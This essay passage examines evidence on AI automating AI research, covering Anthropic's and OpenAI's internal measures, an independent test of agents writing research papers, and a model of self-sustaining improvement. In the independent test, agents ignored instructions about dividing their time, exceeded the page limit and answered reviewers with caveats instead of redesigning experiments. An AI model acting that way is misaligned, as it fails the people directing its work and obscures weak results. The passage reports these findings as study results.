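Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model by separating the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities affect whether improvements in algorithms become self-sustaining. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd likewise thinks that skill at long coding tasks matters more than advanced mathematics for starting this feedback loop. AI may also speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic for overlooking.

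AI is already far better than typical people at some of this work. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

But such gains may run out quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it 100 times cheaper reduces the total to $50.5 million, and no further improvement can bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where software can easily check the results,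 so progress could stall at the parts of research that are hard to check.

### What the companies measure

The best-known figure on AI's role in research comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

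According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its staff have.

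The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this, OpenAI means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that can also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

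OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It counts time agents spend on failed approaches the same as time they spend on successful ones.

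OpenAI's other findings are more informative about skill. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. The agents look much more like a large support staff than an independent researcher, though one made up of expert programmers rather than typical adults.

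Anthropic has also tested how well Claude judges what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic picked the 129 moments it tested because the human's choice left room for improvement. The result shows that Claude can often improve on a weak decision, but not that it usually decides better than a researcher.

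### An independent test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

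The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The agents did better at this than expected, since most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance thought they would get stuck on technical errors.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

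Some of these failures support the view that research needs rare expertise. Researchers take years to learn when a negative result means something and how to rescue a failing project. Other failures were much more ordinary. The agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, ignored instructions about how to divide their time, and exceeded the nine-page limit, which a typical office worker could have followed.

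Failing to follow the plot of a film probably wouldn't hold up AI research, but losing track of instructions over several days does, so some gaps in everyday skills do matter. Some of the skills a system needs to become weak AGI may therefore also be skills it needs to do research on its own.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. But the tests predate GPT-6 Astra, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

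It's also unclear how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. A company might improve its models mainly by having agents make thousands of small changes and keep those that raise a score, which they already do well. In that case, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could become strong even while agents still failed to write good papers.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the capabilities index makes research at least 15% more productive. They get this figure by assuming that algorithms have recently improved about as fast as research effort has grown, both tripling each year, and that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by about 6.5% on their scale.

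They estimate the actual gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The survey figure is probably too high. METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of about 1.55 times, with low confidence. The table applies the same calculation to both figures. The last column shows how much the loop would eventually multiply an improvement from outside it, such as one due to extra staff.

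| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | about 3% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | about 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| roughly 10 times | about 15% | 1 | no limit |

Even these strengths may be too high, because research needs more than staff time. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms of all kinds together improve tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The loop would then be just above the threshold according to the staff survey, but still far below it according to Redwood Research's guess. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

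In the same model, if copies of AI help only by adding to the supply of workers, their effect depends on the share of research spending that goes on running them. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold, even on the most favourable estimate of what skill is worth. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still fairly low, but they also quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

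Direct estimates of the speed of progress are also inconclusive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. Two months later, METR roughly estimated a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. These findings are compatible if the true rate is slightly below two or if the doubling is recent.

A loop with a strength of 0.5 can eventually double the pace of progress as long as companies keep adding staff and chips, so a twofold acceleration would not show that the loop sustains itself. Whether the loop's strength is rising matters more. Cunningham and colleagues think it is, and their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

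Better data would improve forecasts of automated AI research more than better forecasting models would. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast this automation, and that almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of a company's research budget spent on capital rather than labour.

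### Which forecast to use

The 2026 evidence best fits an AI that is expert in some areas but has gaps in others. AI that probably isn't weak AGI is already speeding up research to some extent, mainly by programming and running experiments, where it is far more skilled than the typical adult. Running many copies adds to the effect, but each copy has the skills of a good engineer in this work. AI's limited research judgement may be why the loop of AI improving AI doesn't yet seem to sustain itself.

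Forecasts of research milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher, are therefore the most useful for predicting takeoff. This is true even if research needs rare expertise, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have it by definition. Strong AGI is a less suitable milestone because it also requires the ability to write great novels and symphonies, which AI research doesn't need. The date of strong AGI matters to people who want to know when AI will match the best experts in every field, including their own.

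The date of weak AGI is more useful for predicting changes in ordinary work. An employer who wants a system to learn an office job, remember corrections and handle whatever comes up needs one without large gaps in its abilities. The date would also help predict takeoff if many copies of a system with a typical worker's skill could do most of the research, but then the cost of running each copy and the supply of chips would matter as much as skill.

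Weak AGI and faster research could also arrive together without one causing the other. If poor memory and a tendency to lose track of instructions are holding back both, a single improvement in long-term learning could give a system the everyday skills it still lacks and let it manage a research project for weeks.
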